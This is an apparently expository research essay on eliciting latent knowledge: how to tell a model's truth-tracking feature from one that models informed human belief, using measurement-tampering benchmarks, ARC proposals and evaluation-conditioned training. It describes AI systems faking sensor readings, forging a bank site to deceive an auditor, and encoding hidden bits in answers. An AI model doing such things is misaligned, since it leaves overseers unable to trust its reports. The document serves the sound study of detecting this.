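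A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random stories would not help much, but the reporter could use its answers as a code. If people don't know the answers to twenty yes/no questions, the reporter can encode twenty bits in its answers, and the second system could learn to decode them. Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes this harder. ARC thought the reporter would often still have some freedom to encode information, and gave prizes to proposals that left it only the harder task of doing so with consistent answers.

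*ELK Proposal* tries to make honesty improve the predictor's forecasts. The predictor computes for part of its time, then a component called the encoder passes its conclusions to a simulated human, who thinks for a while. A decoder passes the result back, and the predictor finishes its forecast. If the encoder passed on nonsense, the simulated human's share of the time would be wasted and the forecast would be worse. The handover happens at random moments so that the encoder can't distinguish messages that will be used in the forecast from messages that will be used to answer a question.

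Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a way this could fail. The encoder could show the simulated human footage from extra, imaginary cameras instead of explaining what has happened. The footage would be accurate, so it would help with the forecast as much as an honest explanation. But in some situations, the thief's trick would also have fooled cameras in those positions, and the simulated human would think the diamond was safe. The proposal's author thought it 90% likely that every simple design has a counterexample.

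ARC was more hopeful. In its 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. After the contest, a member of the team put the chance of finding one at maybe a third. Both estimates concern the worst case, so they are weak evidence about whether a particular test would work on a particular language model.

### Extrapolating to a better judge

Several entrants suggested training on judgments of increasing quality, in the hope that the model would continue the series. If H(1) is a hurried judgment, H(2) a careful one and H(3) the result of a long investigation, a model trained on all three might learn to answer as the limit of the series would. The Alignment Research Center objected that it might instead learn H(4) or H(10), which is still a better-informed B. Tagging each judgment with its number prevents the model from using one judge for every case,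 because it has to reproduce the mistakes of each. But the model then learns how answers depend on the tag, and the data don't determine how it should answer for a tag that no judge has had.

Harris and colleagues ran experiments close to this proposal. Besides the arithmetic task described earlier, they trained a model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked for an "unbiased" article, a label that did not appear in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without the labels.

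The original model, given the same instruction and no training on biased articles, scored 82.0%. It had already learned what even-handed writing looks like, so the labels may have helped mainly by preserving what it had learned. In both experiments, people could describe the better judge and check its verdicts, whereas ARC's objection concerns judges who know more than anyone who has supplied a label.

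## What labels would tell them apart?

A label helps the researcher find T only if T and B give different answers to the question and the label does not come from the belief that B models. Trusted labels fail the first condition. An expert's opinion on a hard question fails the second, because it matches a feature for that expert's belief even when the expert is wrong.

### What one label is worth

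Suppose R1 marks a program as insecure and R2 marks it as secure. A test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, and is right 99% of the time, finds the program insecure. If R1 reads T, and T is right, this result had a probability of 0.99. If R2 reads T, it had a probability of 0.01. The label therefore provides

log₂(0.99 / 0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits

in favour of R1. Choosing between two equally likely candidates takes one bit, so a single label of this kind is enough.

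The calculation assumes that T is right whenever it disagrees with B. If T is right in only nine out of ten disagreements, the label matches T with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 and gives about 3 bits of evidence. If T is right in half of them, the label gives none. If T is right in fewer than half, even perfect labels favour B on average. The test therefore works only on models that are right about things informed people get wrong.

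The researcher should also choose her questions before she knows the answers, and include some where R1's and R2's verdicts are reversed. If she collects labels only for programs that turned out to be insecure, a feature that marks every program as insecure will match them all.

### A fact the supervisor cannot see

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which a supervisor's evidence can mislead. One is a Python version of the SmartVault. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run code that changes the list. Three printouts report the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond".

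In one example, the code fixes the shine reading at the right value, replaces the description with a false one, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three printouts look normal. A supervisor who sees only the printouts will believe the diamond is safe, so a B for this supervisor predicts "safe", while T predicts "gone". The experimenters can inspect the list, so their label meets both conditions, like the labels from ARC's operator, who knows what trick he used.

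Someone might reply that the feature was really tracking what a person would believe after looking inside the vault. That belief does fit the label. But it belongs to a better-informed person, so it is a different candidate, and the researcher should have given it its own probability before the test. Suppose she thinks that a probe reads one of three features:

| Candidate | Probability before the label | Probability after a 99% reliable label of "gone" |
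|---|---|---|
| T | 0.500 | 0.795 |
| Belief of someone who sees only the printouts | 0.375 | 0.006 |
| Belief of someone who looks inside the vault | 0.125 | 0.199 |

The probe itself marked the diamond as gone. Before the label, T was as likely as the two belief features together. Afterwards, it was about four times as likely as the two together, because one of them had made a wrong prediction. If the researcher could change the reference person after seeing each label, B would fit any result and so make no predictions. Fixing the person in advance prevents this.

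More labels of the same kind won't raise T much further, because T and the belief of someone who looks inside the vault match on all of them. The researcher would need a fact that this person couldn't see either.

### An answer that a machine checks

Another dataset contains short programs with some test cases. One program is supposed to add two numbers, *x* and *y*, but returns 2*x* instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who saw only the test results would accept it, but running it on 1 and 2 would return 2 instead of 3.

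For harder programs, a computer can compare thousands of outputs with those of a trusted solution. The label is then only as reliable as that solution. For most of their problems, Roger and colleagues treated programs by GPT-4 as correct, with an estimated error rate below 5%. A label that is right 95% of the time provides log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, of evidence. Even a thousand right outputs don't show that a program is correct, though a single wrong one shows that it is faulty.

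B could fit these labels too if it were redefined as what a programmer would believe after seeing the computer's result. But if the researcher had already defined the reference human as a programmer who sees only the listed tests, the redefined B would again be a different candidate with its own prior probability.

A machine check also allows a stricter test, in which the computer checks ten thousand new programs and reports only how many each probe got right. Nobody would learn the verdict on any particular program, so the check would not make a feature for what people *will eventually* believe match the labels any better. A feature for what someone *would* believe if shown the verdict could still match every label. But the network would have to work out the verdict to compute that belief, so on these programs the feature would be as useful to the researcher as T.

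### An outcome that arrives later

A third dataset contains stories about AI systems that have to make a profit. In one, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to fake it. It plans to forge the bank's website, send the auditor a deceptive email and invent transaction records. The auditor can look at the website, phone the bank and analyse the transactions. If all three checks passed, a well-informed observer would believe that the money was there. In real life, the company would find out whether it was there by trying to spend it, and the result would provide a label.

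After the payment failed, informed people would change their minds, so B could still fit the label if it modeled their beliefs at that later date. A researcher could reject that version of B if she had specified informed belief on the day of the audit. But the model's training data must also end before the outcome. Otherwise the data may include reports of the collapse, and even people's current beliefs would match T.

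Outcomes of uncertain events provide less evidence. Suppose T gives an event a probability of 0.7, B gives it 0.5, and T is well calibrated. The expected evidence in favour of T is

0.7 log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits.

It would take about 56 independent forecasts like this to provide as much evidence as the one label about the insecure program.

The stories have no real outcomes. To save money, Roger and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the auditor would find and whether the account would really contain the money. The "true" answers are therefore a reader's conclusions about a story, and a feature that represents what an attentive reader would believe could match them as well as T does.

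### Detecting measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues designed the datasets to study *measurement tampering*, where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a bad result looks good. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some are wrong. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tested methods for separating "real positives", such as a diamond that looks safe and is safe, from "fake positives", such as a diamond that only looks safe. They used the true labels for the untrusted part to score the methods and to decide which ones to present in the main paper, but not to train them.

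Every measurement is positive in both groups, so a probe for the supervisor's belief would give the same output for both groups and have an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC can therefore distinguish T from this version of B, whereas the earlier experiments with reviews and sums could not distinguish T from informed belief.

The most successful method used examples of incomplete tampering, such as when a thief fakes two of three sensors but the third still detects the theft. The researchers fitted a probe to separate examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, hoping that it would also respond when the thief had faked all three. The measurements supply the labels for this probe, so nobody has to recognise the tampering.

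On the vault data, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, the tampering probe did best. Some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they ranked fake profits above real ones. Their training labels were correct, but what they learned gave the wrong ranking on harder examples. On the programs, no method beat the simplest baselines. Neither the programs nor a fourth dataset, about edited texts, contained botched tampering that left strong evidence.

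*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the benchmark's researchers, explains why they prefer to look for such evidence. Looking for confident and consistent features isn't enough if what humans think is more prominent in a model than what is true, and the researchers consider this very likely for models trained on human text. Even then, tampering may leave traces in the network. However, a commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the forum announcement of the benchmark, doubted that anyone could build several robust measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do.

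Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the vault and the stories to test a method that searches for rival candidates directly. ACE trains two classifiers that both match the trusted labels, then trains them to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. If the researcher expects at least 10% of examples to separate the candidates, ACE does this on the top 10%. It builds on the same idea as DivDis, from Yoonho Lee and colleagues' *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023), which uses a few labels from the new examples to choose between the resulting classifiers.

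In the tampering experiments, ACE could choose between classifiers without such labels because the thief never tampers when the diamond is safe, so whenever the classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "gone" must be right. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe's AUROC on the vault data and fell further behind on the stories. The tampering probe scored 0.985 and 0.961. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86, but Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

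A researcher choosing between T and B has no such rule, since informed people make mistakes in both directions. American geologists rejected the true claim that continents move, and experts may accept a false claim about a program. ACE could show her questions on which two candidates disagree, but she would still need a label for at least one of them.

Other recent tests measure slightly different things. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from examples on which a model is known to behave normally and tests whether a new output depends on the same internal mechanisms. Like Mallen and colleagues' detector, this method could miss a model that always reports informed belief. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test of whether a monitor can detect that a model has changed its answer under harmful pressure. The baseline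 is the model's answer without the pressure, which could come from either T or B.

### Asking for an ideal evaluator

In *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues aim to steer models towards behaviour better aligned than any they can directly train for. Their method, Evaluation-Conditioned Training (ECT), describes the evaluator in every training prompt, then describes a better one after training. Their experiments don't require anyone to supply better labels.

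In the experiment on one-digit sums, the suggestibility levels stated in training ranged from 33% to 100%, and the final test used 0%. In the experiment on political articles, each prompt also described the evaluator's perspective in a sentence. The final test's prompts described an "UNBIASED" evaluator who would apply equal rigour to all political views. A control group trained on the same prompts with the descriptions shuffled, so they no longer matched the feedback.

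| Result in the final test | Original model | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political writing | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Correct verdicts on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate on sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

Shuffled descriptions didn't help, so the improvement came from matching each description to its feedback, not from the extra words. In the political experiment, models with correct descriptions also refused less often than models without descriptions (a rate of 0.005 compared with 0.038). But the judge and the model that wrote the training articles came from the same family, so Harris and colleagues treat the political scores as evidence only of the effect's direction.

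The false-positive rates on the sums appear to be shares of all verdicts, since the original model's rate and accuracy add up to 100%. If so, the trained models' average rate of 21.6% means they still accepted about 43% of the wrong answers, because about half of the proposed answers were wrong. The rate varied widely across the nine runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points.

In training, honest answers already received more reward whenever the suggestibility level was below 67%. In about half of the prompts, training had therefore rewarded the behaviour that the 0% evaluator called for. Without descriptions, accepting a wrong sum received the same reward on average as rejecting it, so checking the sum didn't increase the reward. The descriptions restored information that averaging had removed, but they didn't require the model to predict the judgments of an evaluator who knew more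 than the previous ones.

The political experiment required a larger step, because no training description specified balance. But balance lies between the progressive and conservative perspectives, so this experiment didn't require a better-informed judge either.

If a prompt describes an evaluator who is never mistaken, the model might answer with its own best estimate, which would be T. Or it might infer which real evaluators could fit the description and predict what an excellent team of experts would say. Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model may discount an implausible description and respond to the kinds of evaluation its developers actually use. They expect models to take even hypothetical descriptions seriously to some extent, because a description can give a model new information about how people will judge it, but they are uncertain about this. In a forum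 comment, Harris suggests asking a model to follow its constitution, its developer's written principles, as judged by a team of alignment researchers. A model that did exactly this would report a well-informed human belief.

Labels that tell the two apart could show whether a model extrapolates toward truth or toward informed human belief. Researchers might train the model on verdicts about programs from programmers of different abilities, describe each programmer in the prompt, and then ask for the verdict of a perfect judge. If they used hidden machine checks to score the answers on programs that even the best programmers misjudged, a model that had learned only to imitate better programmers would do badly.

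### Questions that nobody can ever decide

Suppose the researcher obtains 50 deciding labels and R1 matches all of them. If R1 were wrong on 6% of such questions, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this well. This result is good evidence about other questions of the same kind, but she also wants to use R1 on questions that no label will ever settle. For example, she may want to know whether a plan she rejected would have caused a disaster. Nobody will carry out the plan, so the tie on this question is not transient.

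One remaining alternative is a feature that represents what people would believe after the best available check. It matches T wherever a check exists and ordinary informed opinion everywhere else. All 50 labels fit this feature, just as trusted labels fit the original B.

She can still test it on questions that the model has no reason to think anyone can check. Suppose she has secretly recorded what happened inside a vault, and nothing in the prompt or the training data suggests that a recording exists. The rival feature should match what people without the recording would believe, while T should match what the recording shows. If R1 keeps matching secret labels like these, she has evidence that it doesn't depend on whether people could find out the answer.

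To trust R1 on the rejected plan, she must also assume that the network represents truth the same way on questions that really are undecidable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects progress on methods that depend on generalisation to come mostly from experiments, unless there are dramatic advances in theory. Experiments can test this assumption on more and more kinds of questions, but only on questions that someone or something can decide.
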